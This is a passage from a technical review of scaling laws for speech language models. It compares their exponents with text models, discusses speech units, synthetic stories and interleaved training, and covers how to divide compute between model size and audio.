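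If a team divides its compute optimally between N and D, the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of αβ/(α + β). This exponent is 0.122 for speech and 0.175 for text. Ten times the compute therefore removes 25% of the loss above the floor for speech and 33% for text, and speech would need 27 times the compute to remove 33%. By this measure, speech models improve more slowly than text models, but the difference is far smaller than on the grammar test. One possible reason is that much of what a speech model learns as its loss falls is about sound and does not help it with grammar or stories.

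### What "three orders of magnitude" means

In both text and speech models, test accuracy rose almost linearly as loss fell, then began to level off. Cuervo and Marxer therefore fitted accuracy directly to compute, using Q ∝ C^γ, where Q is accuracy and C is compute. The last two columns of the table show how much a speech model's compute must increase to match the gain a text model gets from two or ten times the compute.

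| Test | γ, text | γ, speech | Ratio | Text 2× | Text 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP, sBLIMP) | 0.066 | 0.021 | 3.14 | 9× | 1,400× |
| Topic StoryCloze | 0.039 | 0.025 | 1.56 | 3× | 36× |
| Spoken StoryCloze | 0.046 | 0.017 | 2.71 | 6.5× | 510× |

According to the abstract of *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, the linguistic performance of speech models scales "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly" than that of text models. This does not mean that a speech model always needs about 1,000 times the compute of a text model, although the paper can be read that way because it multiplies the increase in text compute by 10^3.14 to get the increase for speech.

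The fitted formulas instead imply that the ratio of 3.14 is a power applied to the text model's compute factor. To increase accuracy by a factor r, a text model needs k = r^(1/0.066) times its current compute, and a speech model needs r^(1/0.021) times, which equals k^3.14. If text needs twice the compute, speech needs about 9 times, and if text needs 100 times, speech needs about 1.9 million times. The figure of "three orders of magnitude" applies only when text needs ten times the compute.

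These figures measure improvement from each model's own starting point. Estimating how much compute a speech model would need to match a particular text model also requires knowing the height of each curve. No single multiplier describes that gap, because it grows with scale. Each time the text model's compute increases tenfold, the ratio of speech compute to text compute needed to match it on grammar grows about 140-fold.

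Ten times the compute would raise a text model's accuracy on grammar from 60% to about 70%, and a speech model's from 60% to 63%.

The low density of language in audio cannot fully explain the slower pace. If speech differed from text only in needing about six units per text token, speech models would need a fixed multiple of the compute that text models need, and the exponents for speech and text would be equal.

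The exact multipliers are uncertain because the exponents are so small. Rounding the exponents to three decimal places means that the figure of 1,400 could be anywhere between 1,100 and 1,750. The tests are also noisy. *GSLM2* (2026), which describes a newer textless system, reports that the official spoken StoryCloze test set has 1,871 stories. On a test of that size, a score near 57% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.7 points that doubling the compute should add. An exponent of 0.017 can therefore be detected only across a wide range of compute.

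### Synthetic spoken stories

Cuervo and Marxer suspected that ordinary speech corpora are poor material for learning how events follow from one another. Their models can process 2,050 units at a time, which is less than two minutes of speech or roughly a dozen sentences, while the plot of an audiobook extends over many pages. Corpora made for training speech recognisers often consist of fragments too short to contain a sequence of events.

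They therefore took Tiny Stories, an artificial collection of short, simple stories, and used a speech synthesiser to read it aloud in a single voice. The resulting dataset, sTinyStories, contains 72,000 hours of speech. Each story fits within the model's context window.

Cuervo and Marxer tested the value of sTinyStories by training one set of models on a single pass through the audiobooks and another on the same number of units from sTinyStories. The models trained on sTinyStories did better on both StoryCloze tests at every model size. This might have been because the same synthesiser produced the voice in sTinyStories and in the tests, but these models still did better when Cuervo and Marxer made a new version of the test with several different voices.

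Some of the improvement may still come from the similarity in genre between Tiny Stories and StoryCloze. Both consist of very short stories about everyday events, while audiobooks are more varied. The experiment shows that such stories help with StoryCloze, but it did not test whether they help a model understand other kinds of speech.

The method also relies on text, even though the language model receives only sound. It needs written stories and a synthesiser that can read them aloud, which limits its use for unwritten languages, one of the original reasons for developing textless models.

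The synthetic stories affect the scaling results too. They make up 44% of the units in the full training set, so the StoryCloze exponents for speech come from models trained heavily on short stories. The loss figures are less affected because Cuervo and Marxer measured loss only on other speech.

### Longer units made the tests harder

Using longer units is another way to fit more language into a model's window. Cuervo and Marxer tried unigram tokenisation, a text-processing method that replaces common strings of symbols with single tokens. A vocabulary of 5,000 tokens shortened the data from 10.9 billion to 6.3 billion tokens, so each window held about 1.7 times as much speech.

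They trained models of up to 309 million parameters on the shortened sequences. Loss again fell steadily with compute, but scores on the language tests rose more slowly than before. On Spoken StoryCloze, extra compute did not seem to help. Lower loss therefore does not guarantee better language skills when the units change.

Cuervo and Marxer had no explanation for the result and found it counter-intuitive, since other researchers had successfully used such tokens for speech recognition. One possibility is that merging makes small differences in pronunciation matter more. Two recordings of the same word may differ in one original unit but share most of the others. Once the method groups those units into longer tokens, the recordings may have no token in common.

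The constants fitted to these runs are E = 1.42, A = 3.85, B = 8.90, α = 0.15 and β = 0.16. The loss floor, E, is puzzlingly low. Grouping units loses no information, so a second of speech should be equally unpredictable with or without grouping. Since each token now covers more speech, the floor per token should rise from 1.73 to about 3.0. Cuervo and Marxer may have divided the loss by the original number of units, but the floor should then have stayed near 1.73. The fit covers less than a ninefold range of data, which may be too little to estimate the floor accurately.

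### Repeating the audio

Large speech models soon run out of new recordings, so Cuervo and Marxer also measured the value of repetition. They used a formula from Muennighoff and colleagues that converts repeated data into an equivalent amount of new data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique units, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ replaces D in the loss formula. The constant R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and a higher R* means a slower decline. The fit gave an R* of 25.0 for speech, compared with 15.4 for text.

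With these constants, ten passes through a speech corpus are about as useful as one pass through a corpus 8.6 times as large. For text, the figure is 7.8. Ten passes through the 160,000 hours would therefore be about as useful as one pass through 1.4 million hours. The formula also implies that no amount of repetition could be more useful than one pass through a corpus 26 times the size of the original, but the experiments stopped at about ten passes.

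A similar constant describes models larger than the best size for their unique data. It was 31.0 for speech and 5.31 for text, so the benefit of extra parameters diminished more slowly in speech models. Because 31.0 is higher than the speech constant for further passes, 25.0, Cuervo and Marxer recommend that compute for parameters grow faster than compute for further passes.

### Doubts about the exponents

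According to a footnote in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026), Cuervo and Marxer may have overestimated how much compute speech needs because they used fixed hyperparameters across all compute budgets, a practice known to scale poorly.

The criticism applies most clearly to the peak learning rate, which was 0.0005 for all five model sizes. If that rate suited the small models better than the large ones, the large models would have underperformed and the exponents would be too low. Cuervo and Marxer did increase the batch size from 64 sequences for the smallest model to 512 for the largest, and they matched each learning-rate schedule to the length of the run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended for text. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a learning rate tuned for each model size, so it is unknown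 how large any error is.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the Pythia text models were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size. That is more than 20,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 43 for the largest. Cuervo and Marxer expected text models with a better balance of parameters and training data to scale better, which would widen the gap with speech.

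That is probably right about the level of performance but not about the exponent. The small Pythia models spent most of their compute on tokens that improved them little, so they look weak for their compute and the improvement toward the largest model looks steeper. Under the text constants above, the part of the loss above the floor would fall with an exponent of about 0.27 from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, compared with 0.175 for models of the best size for their compute. If the fit used only fully trained Pythia models, its text exponents are probably too high, and so are the ratios of text to speech exponents.

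Cuervo and Marxer call any extrapolation from their curves optimistic. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and it may level off earlier for speech than for text because each window of speech contains less language. They also warn that the loss curve may bend at larger scales.

All the speech results come from English models with fewer than a billion parameters and from one encoder. The only other units tested were longer groupings of that encoder's output, and even those changed the exponents considerably. The 0.021 figure therefore applies to one recipe, not to speech in general. Maimon and colleagues report that a different recipe far outperformed the compute-optimal results these scaling laws predict. Cuervo has since released final checkpoints from the study on Hugging Face, so other researchers can rerun the tests on them.

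## Can better speech units or added text close the gap?

Better speech units and added text both narrow the gap between speech and text models, but on different tests. Adding text, especially by starting from a trained text model, mainly improves scores on story understanding. Better speech units also improve scores on words and grammar. In the largest experiment with new units, by a team at Meta, speech models were estimated to need about 100 times as much data as text models to match them, down from about 10,000 times.

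### Speech and text in one model

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 250 models on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and computer code. They represented speech as HuBERT units, 50 per second, from a set of 2,000. Text tokens and speech units shared one vocabulary, so a single network could predict either.

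The team first fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to each kind of data separately, using models with 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They then trained models on pairs, with half the tokens from each kind. For speech and text, their law for the average loss is

L(N, D_s, D_t) = (L_s + L_t)/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(D_s + D_t)^β

Here D_s and D_t are the amounts of speech and text, and L_s and L_t are the losses of two separate models of size N, one trained only on speech and the other only on text. The constant C is the synergy, which is the most that learning from both can lower the average loss. The last two terms are the competition, which is the loss added because speech and text share limited parameters and training.

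Suppose C is 0.10. If the competition terms add up to 0.15, the joint model's average loss is 0.05 higher than that of the two separate models. If a larger model and more data shrink those terms to 0.04, it is 0.06 lower. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the crossover the competition barrier. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that the barrier exists because synergy is constant in the law, while competition depends on model size and the amount of data. Any pair with a positive C must therefore cross the barrier eventually, and the gain can never exceed C.

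The law predicted that competition between speech and text would vanish at about 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a model of that size, more than four times larger than any used to fit the law, and found that the competition had vanished. This tested the law beyond the range it was fitted on, but only at a single point. The law describes an average over speech and text, so it does not show how much of the benefit went to speech.

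In the separate fits for speech and text, the printed constants for text (A = 492.51, B = 1987.40, E = 2.42, α = 0.18 and β = 0.22) can't be right. They give a loss of 18.4 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, whereas random guessing among the 65,536 tokens in the vocabulary gives 11.1. The speech constants, with α = 0.31 and β = 0.24, give a plausible 3.6. The higher exponents for speech are therefore not good evidence that speech scales faster than text.

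### Starting from a text model

In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues mixed speech and text within the same sentence. For example, "the cat sat on" might appear as text tokens and "the mat" as speech units. They chose spoken stretches of random length, averaging ten words, until speech made up 30% of the words. To continue such a sequence well, the model has to connect a word's sound with its spelling, which lets it apply what it learned from text to speech.

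The training data included 84,000 hours of recorded English and 30,000 hours of synthetic spoken stories, both in speech-only and interleaved form, plus ordinary text. Training started from existing text models instead of random parameters. The choice of text model mattered a great deal. Starting from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 produced better speech models than starting from several text models about three times its size. With that starting point, interleaving beat speech-only training on the story tests after as few as 5,000 updates, or about 720 million tokens, and its lead seemed to grow with more training.

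Maimon and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at five compute budgets between 2.1 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, skipping sizes unsuited to a given budget. On Topic StoryCloze, the smallest model did best up to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and larger ones did better beyond that. At the largest budget, the best model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4.2 billion tokens. For the same budget, the law that Cuervo and Marxer fitted to textless models gives an optimum of 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens.

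Each budget had at most four models, spaced far apart in size, which is too few to locate the best size. The best model at the largest budget was also the largest tested, so the optimum could be larger. Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack fidelity" to identify it. The larger versions of Qwen2.5 are also better text models, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of size from the benefit of a better starting model. The budgets also leave out the compute used to train the original text models.

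The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens, using 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. It scored 88.3% on Topic StoryCloze, compared with 78.0% for Cuervo and Marxer's largest textless model, which used about 4 × 10²⁰. Under Cuervo and Marxer's exponent of 0.025 for that test, a textless model would need about 140 times the compute to make the same gain. But on sBLIMP, which tests grammar, the interleaved model scored 59.8%, slightly below the textless model's 61.3%.

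The new model's score of 66.7% on Spoken StoryCloze calls for some caution because the test uses the same voice as the synthetic training stories. With four other voices, the score fell to 60.3%, although the Topic StoryCloze score stayed at 88.3%. In an earlier experiment, a small model trained only on synthetic stories also did worse with unfamiliar voices, scoring 72.4% on Topic StoryCloze compared with 81.2% in the familiar voice. Adding real recordings to the training data brought both scores to between 81% and 82%.

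The 7-billion-parameter model also still performed worse on speech than on text. It chose the right ending for 72.5% of the Spoken StoryCloze items when they were presented as text and 60.3% when they were presented as speech. The original Qwen2.5 had scored 75.1% on the text version. The model evidently had some knowledge of how stories work that it could use with text but not with speech.

Results from commercial systems suggest that larger models trained on far more text can overcome much of this difference. For *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues gave several chat models pairs of recordings and told them to choose the better one. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 chose correctly 91.0% of the time on sBLIMP and 99.6% on Spoken StoryCloze. Voxtral, an open model with 24 billion parameters, scored 79.9% and 97.3%. These scores come from answers to instructions, not from probabilities, so they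 are not strictly comparable with the others in this section. They are also little evidence of how quickly a model can learn a language from sound, because these systems learned much of their language from text.

### Units as long as a syllable

Another approach is to improve the speech units. *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses units that are long from the start, whereas Cuervo and Marxer had tried merging short units into longer ones without success. The encoder, Sylber, divides a recording into stretches that roughly match syllables and averages its internal vectors within each stretch. The k-means algorithm then sorts these averages into 5,000 to 40,000 clusters. This gives four or five units per second, close to the rate of text tokens.

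The team further trained small text models on the same audio, using either syllable units or HuBERT units. The table gives results for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with 20,000 syllable clusters. Each row adds audio to the one before. The last column gives the perplexity of each model's generated speech, which measures how improbable the transcript is under a text model, so lower is better.

| Training audio | Units | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Spoken StoryCloze | Perplexity |
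|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | HuBERT | 53.0 | 64.8 | 53.8 | 237 |
| | Syllable | 55.3 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 316 |
| + Libri-Light audiobooks | HuBERT | 56.8 | 71.0 | 53.4 | 151 |
| | Syllable | 60.7 | 70.0 | 51.9 | 207 |
| + synthetic stories | HuBERT | 57.0 | 79.6 | 57.3 | 86 |
| | Syllable | 60.6 | 80.2 | 58.9 | 183 |

When trained on all the audio, the syllable model processed 1.24 billion units instead of 6.04 billion and needed about a fifth of the compute. Training took 3 hours instead of 8.5 on eight GPUs. Its grammar score was higher, and its story scores were about the same, since differences of one or two points are within the noise of these tests.

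The syllable model was much worse at generating speech, with more than twice the perplexity. Some of the gap may come from its synthesiser, which differed from the one used with HuBERT units. Lee and colleagues say its perplexity fell more steeply, which is true per unit of training data, but for the same added audio it fell by only 42%, compared with 64% with HuBERT units.

The study shows a large saving in compute, but it can't show whether syllables improve the scaling exponent, because it tested only three amounts of data and the last increase also changed the kind of data. Shorter sequences are clearly not enough to match text. Higuchi and colleagues trained a small text model on transcripts of 600 hours of audiobooks, and it scored 61.7% on the written grammar test. The syllable model scored 60.6% on the spoken version after training on more than 50,000 hours of speech.

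### GSLM2's encoder

GSLM2 uses no text. It combines a new encoder, SpidR 2.0, with a language model that predicts several kinds of speech unit at once. The encoder has 12 Transformer layers and 90 million parameters and learns from the 960 hours of LibriSpeech.

Two copies of the encoder, a teacher and a student, process each recording. The teacher receives the whole recording, and the student receives it with about half the frames hidden. At each of the top eight layers, a small output layer shared by both copies turns each frame's vector into probabilities for 256 codes. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each hidden frame. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's.

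The two copies could agree trivially by giving every frame the same code, or by giving all codes equal probability. Two extra terms in the loss discourage this. One favours a confident choice of code for each frame, and the other favours using many different codes across the recordings. After training, the most probable code for each frame becomes its speech unit.

Older systems such as the original SpidR encoder, which Meta's team used as a baseline, get their best units by applying k-means after training. Learning the codes during training works better. With 128 units from the same layer of SpidR 2.0 in each case, a language model scored 65.6% on sBLIMP using the learned codes and 62.6% using k-means clusters. The new units also last about 70 to 90 milliseconds, compared with about 40 for the original SpidR, which brings them closer to the average length of a speech sound in the test recordings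 (93 milliseconds, including silences).

### Modelling six streams together

Different layers of the encoder capture different information. Units from the shallower layers gave better results on words and grammar, while those from deeper layers did better on Topic StoryCloze. GSLM2 therefore uses units from six layers, the fifth to the tenth, so that each moment of speech has six units. The language model handles them as follows:

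1. It drops a frame only if all six units are the same as in the frame before. The resulting sequence is about twice as long as one made from a single layer.
2. It converts each unit into a vector and averages the six vectors for that moment.
3. A Transformer reads the averaged vectors and summarises everything so far in a new vector.
4. Six separate output layers use this summary to predict the next unit in each stream.
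5. For generating speech, a small additional network picks the six units one after another, taking account of those already picked, so that they fit together.

Longer sequences contain many repeated units, which a model can easily predict without learning much about language. To address this, the team also trained the same network on single streams with the repeats removed, and required its six-stream predictions to match the single-stream ones wherever a stream changes. Replacing this matching with ordinary next-unit training lowered the sBLIMP score from 67.2% to 57.3%, below the 65.1% of a model with one stream.

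The benefit seems to come from combining different layers. When Higuchi and colleagues filled all six streams with copies of the seventh layer's units, the model scored about the same as the single-stream version. Extra compute does not explain the benefit. GSLM2 needs about three times as much compute as a single-stream model, but giving the single-stream model the same total through larger batches did not improve its overall results.

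The published scores depend on how one reads probabilities from the model. They come from the six separate output layers and count only the moments when a unit changes. Scoring with the network that generates speech, which also predicts repeats, lowers the sBLIMP score from 67.2% to 56.3%. The published method is closer to the scoring of earlier textless models, which also ignores repeats, but it does not measure the probability of the whole six-stream sequence.

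### From 600 to 6 million hours

To measure scaling, Higuchi and colleagues trained models with 90 million parameters on 600 hours of English conversation, 300 million on 6,000 hours, 1.2 billion on 60,000 hours, 2.5 billion on 600,000 hours and 6.5 billion on 6 million hours. For comparison, they trained text models of the same sizes on automatic transcripts of the same audio.

They averaged accuracy on three tests: sBLIMP, Topic StoryCloze and sWUGGY, which pairs a real word with an invented one, such as "brick" and "blick". They then fitted the error, 100 minus the average accuracy, as

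error = a·H^(−γ)

where H is hours of audio. The fits were fairly close, with an R² above 0.92 for every model. The last column of the table shows how much the hours must increase to match the relative gain that a text model gets from ten times the hours.

| Model | Exponent γ | Error removed by 10× the hours | Hours to match text's 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SpidR units | 0.040 | 8.8% | 67× |
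| SpidR 2.0 units | 0.055 | 11.9% | 21× |
| GSLM2, six streams | 0.060 | 12.9% | 16× |
| Text | 0.073 | 15.5% | 10× |

Most of the improvement in the exponent comes from the new encoder's units, which raise it from 0.040 to 0.055. Their advantage therefore grows with scale, from removing about 10% of the errors made with the original units at the smallest scale to about 21% at the largest. Using six streams removed a further share of the errors, which was nearly the same at every scale.

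The exponent rises slightly with six streams, from 0.055 to 0.060, but that may be noise. Over a 10,000-fold increase in hours, the difference changes the error by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point. In a separate experiment with small models, the team retrained the encoder and language model from different random starts, and average accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The effect of changing the encoder is too large to dismiss as noise.

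The team estimates that, at 6 million hours, a speech model with the original units would need about four orders of magnitude more data to match the text model, and GSLM2 would need about two. Both are extrapolations, since even two orders of magnitude would mean 600 million hours, or about 68,000 years of continuous speech. The gap also continues to grow with scale, because the exponent for GSLM2 is still lower than the one for text. Cuervo and Marxer estimate compute rather than hours, so their figures do not measure the same gap.

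The exponents combine the effects of more audio and larger models, because both increased together. Parameters increased 72-fold while hours increased 10,000-fold. If error followed a power law in each, the fitted exponent would equal the exponent for hours plus 0.46 times the exponent for parameters. A team that collected more audio without enlarging its model should therefore expect less improvement than the table implies. The difference may be small at some scales. With 6,000 hours of audiobooks, single-stream models with 90 million and 300 million parameters had almost the same average accuracy.

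The largest GSLM2 model scored 72.9% on sBLIMP, 90.5% on Topic StoryCloze and 63.2% on Spoken StoryCloze. It scored much higher than the interleaved model of Maimon and colleagues on grammar and slightly higher on Topic StoryCloze. It used no text but was trained on more than 50 times as much audio.

### Grammar, noise and tone of voice

Grammar scores on sBLIMP probably make GSLM2 look closer to the text model than it is. Trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, GSLM2 scored 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for the text model on the written version. But the synthesiser that produced the spoken test left clues in some of the ungrammatical sentences by reading certain capitalised words, such as "WHO", letter by letter. When Higuchi and colleagues gave a text model automatic transcripts of the recordings instead of the original sentences, its score rose from 66.8% to 71.0%, partly because of these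 clues. Since sBLIMP makes up a third of the average in the scaling fits, the estimate of two orders of magnitude may be too favourable to speech.

The team therefore also made a spoken version of LongTail-Swap, which swaps words between paired sentences. WordSwap tests meaning ("the boat is sleeping on the mat"), InflectionSwap tests word forms ("he couldn't sleeping last night") and AgreementSwap tests grammatical agreement ("the strategists analyzes"). The table shows percentage accuracy for models trained on audiobooks or their transcripts.

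| Test | Model | 600 hours | 6,000 hours | 60,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSwap | Text | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| | GSLM2 | 62.4 | 75.6 | 79.5 |
| InflectionSwap | Text | 80.6 | 90.9 | 94.2 |
| | GSLM2 | 68.2 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| AgreementSwap | Text | 62.2 | 79.1 | 85.4 |
| | GSLM2 | 59.1 | 69.8 | 69.9 |

On AgreementSwap, the gap grew from 3 points to more than 15, and GSLM2 barely improved between 6,000 and 60,000 hours. The gap on InflectionSwap also widened. The text model was ahead on common words too, so rare words don't explain the gap. However, the team built a new version of LongTail-Swap from each training set's vocabulary, so the test questions differ between training sets. The results show a large gap at each scale but can't reliably show how fast it grows.

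Recording quality also matters. When Higuchi and colleagues trained GSLM2 on 6,000 hours of European Parliament speeches, it scored 6.7 points below the text model on English sBLIMP, whereas with audiobooks it had scored 0.4 points above. On sWUGGY, the gap grew from 3.2 to 11.4 points. The researchers attribute the wider gaps in English to background noise and more varied recording conditions. Models trained on French speeches scored 69.4% on French grammar tests, compared with 95.0% for text models, and the German scores were 72.3% and 88.9%.

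GSLM2 also does not explicitly model prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech). Its units are designed to capture words and speech sounds. This probably makes language easier to learn, but the units can lose the difference between a sincere "great" and a sarcastic one. The tests used in the scaling fits don't measure that difference, so the exponents don't show how well such models learn it.

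## How should a compute budget be divided between model size and audio?

Studies of speech models differ on how to divide extra compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Cuervo and Marxer's fit gives an optimum of about three times the parameters and three times the data, much as in text models. Manakul and colleagues recommend 2.3 times the parameters and 3.8 times the data. The fit by Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple gives nearly the reverse, 3.9 times the parameters and 2.6 times the data.

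| Study | Units per second | Compute (FLOPs) | Runs | Best size grows as | Best data grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 3 to 4 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ | over 400 | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Cuervo and Marxer | about 19 | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁹ | over 50 | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Manakul and colleagues | 100 | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ | 64 | C^0.37 | C^0.58 |
| Ramapuram and colleagues | 80 | 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ | not stated | C^0.59 | C^0.41 |

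If compute increased a thousandfold, the best ratio of data to parameters would barely change under the first two laws, more than quadruple under the third, and fall by more than two-thirds under the fourth.

The result for text has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance. Speech researchers sometimes borrow this result. *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025), for example, used 20 text tokens per parameter, plus half as many speech tokens.

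### SODA's 64 runs

Manakul and colleagues built SODA, a family of language models that predict audio and text in a single sequence. Each frame of audio has eight codec tokens. The first is semantic and mostly captures what the speaker says, while the other seven are acoustic and add details such as the voice. The training sequences alternate between the audio of an utterance and its transcript. Half start with the audio, which teaches the model to transcribe, and half start with the transcript, which teaches it to read aloud.

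SODA's training recipe was settled before its scaling was measured. Making ordinary web text 5% of the training data improved text prediction without harming audio prediction, but larger shares did some harm. Including acoustic tokens did more harm. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 58.6% on sBLIMP, a grammar test, when trained on semantic tokens alone, and 50.9%, barely better than guessing, when trained on all eight semantic and acoustic tokens. Acoustic tokens make up most of what SODA has to predict, so its scaling law mainly describes predicting the details of sound rather than learning grammar.

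For the main experiment, the team trained models with 77 million to 4.2 billion parameters across seven compute budgets. At each budget, they fitted one parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and another to loss against the logarithm of data. They then fitted power laws to the minima of these parabolas and found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.367 and the best amount of data to C^0.579, where C is compute.

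These two exponents should sum to 1, because if C = 6ND, the best size multiplied by the best amount of data must equal C/6 and so grow in proportion to compute. The published exponents sum to 0.946, so the product grows only 78-fold when compute grows 100-fold. The shortfall probably arose because the compute in the runs was not exactly 6ND. Noise in the losses can't explain it. With 6ND fixed, the data axis is the size axis reversed, so both parabolas would reach their minimum at the same run however noisy the points were.

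The size exponent is therefore 0.367 according to the size fit but 0.421 according to the data fit. Manakul and colleagues also fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to all 64 runs:

L = 3.169 + 215,886/N^0.684 + 4,750/D^0.439

This gives exponents of 0.391 for model size and 0.609 for data, which sum to 1 by construction. The second decimal place is clearly unreliable, but data grows faster than model size in every version.

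The ratio at any one budget is less certain. The team projects 13 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 58 at 10²³, while the formula implies only about 8 at 10²⁰. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that parabola fits have systematic errors when the loss curves are lopsided or the runs are not centred on the best model size. SODA's curves are lopsided because loss rises faster when the model is too small than when it is too large. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, however, the discrepancy matters little in practice. According to the formula, choosing 13 tokens per parameter instead of 8 changes a loss of 3.47 by only about 0.003.

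### Apple's diffusion models

Ramapuram and colleagues' models work directly on spectrogram frames rather than discrete units. Each frame is a list of 80 numbers, and there are 80 frames per second. During training, the model receives ten seconds of clean speech and the next 30 seconds mixed with random noise, which ranges from almost none to enough to hide the speech completely. The model learns to estimate a combination of the noise and the clean signal, from which both can be recovered.

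To continue a recording, the model starts with 30 seconds of noise and removes the noise gradually over many passes. A vocoder then turns the finished frames into sound. This method is called continuous diffusion because the model refines continuous values instead of choosing from a fixed set of symbols. It generates all 30 seconds together, whereas SODA generates one token at a time. Its loss is a weighted squared error, so it cannot be compared with SODA's cross-entropy.

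The training data came from 7 million hours of conversational English. The team used ten compute budgets and models with 0.6 million to 11.5 billion parameters, and trained each configuration at least three times from different random starts. They fitted the losses with

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where D is the number of frames, E = 0.0055, A = 0.0638, B = 29.77, α = 0.3995, β = 0.5644 and γ = 0.7051. They needed the outer power γ to bring the average error of the fit below 5%. It has no effect on the best split, because whatever minimises the expression in brackets also minimises that expression raised to a positive power.

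The split for a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs follows from two conditions:

1. The budget fixes the product of parameters and frames: N × D = 10²¹/6 = 1.67 × 10²⁰.
2. At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to data, or back, makes no difference to the loss. This requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Together they give about 820 million parameters and 2.0 × 10¹¹ frames, or 245 frames per parameter. At 80 frames per second, those frames amount to 700,000 hours of audio. The expression in brackets is then 0.00003, which becomes 0.00065 when raised to the power γ. The predicted loss is 0.0061, the same as the team measured for its best run at that budget. The same calculation at 10¹⁸ FLOPs gives about 800 frames per parameter, so the best ratio of frames to parameters falls as compute grows.

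Ramapuram and colleagues estimate that 80 frames carry as much language as four text tokens, so 245 frames per parameter correspond to about 12 text tokens per parameter, fewer than the 20 that suit a text model. They conclude that diffusion models use compute more efficiently than text models at this scale. This does not follow, because the ratio describes how to divide a compute budget between model size and audio, not how much the model gains from that budget.

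### The price of a smaller model

Apple's isoFLOP curves get flatter as compute increases. To measure this, Ramapuram and colleagues counted any loss within 0.001 of the best as equally good. The range of acceptable model sizes widened by about two orders of magnitude as budgets grew. They argue that a team with a large compute budget can therefore choose a much smaller model, which is faster to run, and still come close to the best loss.

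A tolerance of 0.001 is too large to support that conclusion, because the best loss at 10²¹ FLOPs is only 0.00065 above the floor. The table uses the fitted law to estimate how much worse smaller models would do at that budget. The last column gives the compute that a run with the best split would need to reach the same loss.

| Model size | Audio needed | Rise in loss above the floor | Equivalent compute |
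|---|---|---|---|
| 820 million (best) | 0.7 million hours | none | 100% |
| 410 million | 1.4 million hours | 4% | 80% |
| 82 million | 7 million hours | 38% | 14% |
| 8 million | 70 million hours | 152% | 0.4% |

The smallest model is within the tolerance, although it wastes more than 99% of the compute.

Under this law, the percentages in the table are the same at every budget. As the budget grows, the loss above the floor shrinks, so the same percentage becomes a smaller absolute difference and the curves flatten. Whether that difference matters depends on how much the last few ten-thousandths of loss affect the speech.

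Halving the model is still worthwhile for a service with many users. It has the same effect on loss as giving up a fifth of the training compute, and it roughly halves the work of generating speech. The supply of audio is a tighter limit on shrinking the model, because one a tenth of the best size would need all 7 million hours of the training corpus. SODA's formula predicts a larger increase in loss for smaller models. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, halving the model increases the part of the loss above the floor by 8%, and using a tenth of the best size more than doubles it.

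### One budget under four laws

The exponents show how the best split changes with compute, but not what it is at a given budget. The next table applies each law to two budgets. The text row uses the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, and the SODA row starts from the team's projection of 13 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

| Law | Units per parameter at 10¹⁹ | Units per parameter at 10²¹ | Best size at 10²¹ | Data at 10²¹ |
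|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 20 | 20 | 2.9 billion | 58 billion tokens |
| Cuervo and Marxer | 146 | 160 | 1.0 billion | 2.4 million hours |
| Manakul and colleagues | 8 | 21 | 2.8 billion | at most 0.17 million hours |
| Ramapuram and colleagues | 540 | 245 | 0.8 billion | 0.7 million hours |

SODA happens to match the text rule near 10²¹ FLOPs, but only in passing, since its ratio keeps rising. (That budget is about three times the largest in SODA's sweep and 25 times the largest single-pass run by Cuervo and Marxer.)

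Using the text law to divide a speech model's compute budget can waste much of it. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the text law recommends a model with 2.9 billion parameters. Apple's own law predicts that this model would only match the loss of a run that used less than half the compute but divided it well between model size and audio.

### Does the rate of units explain the disagreement?

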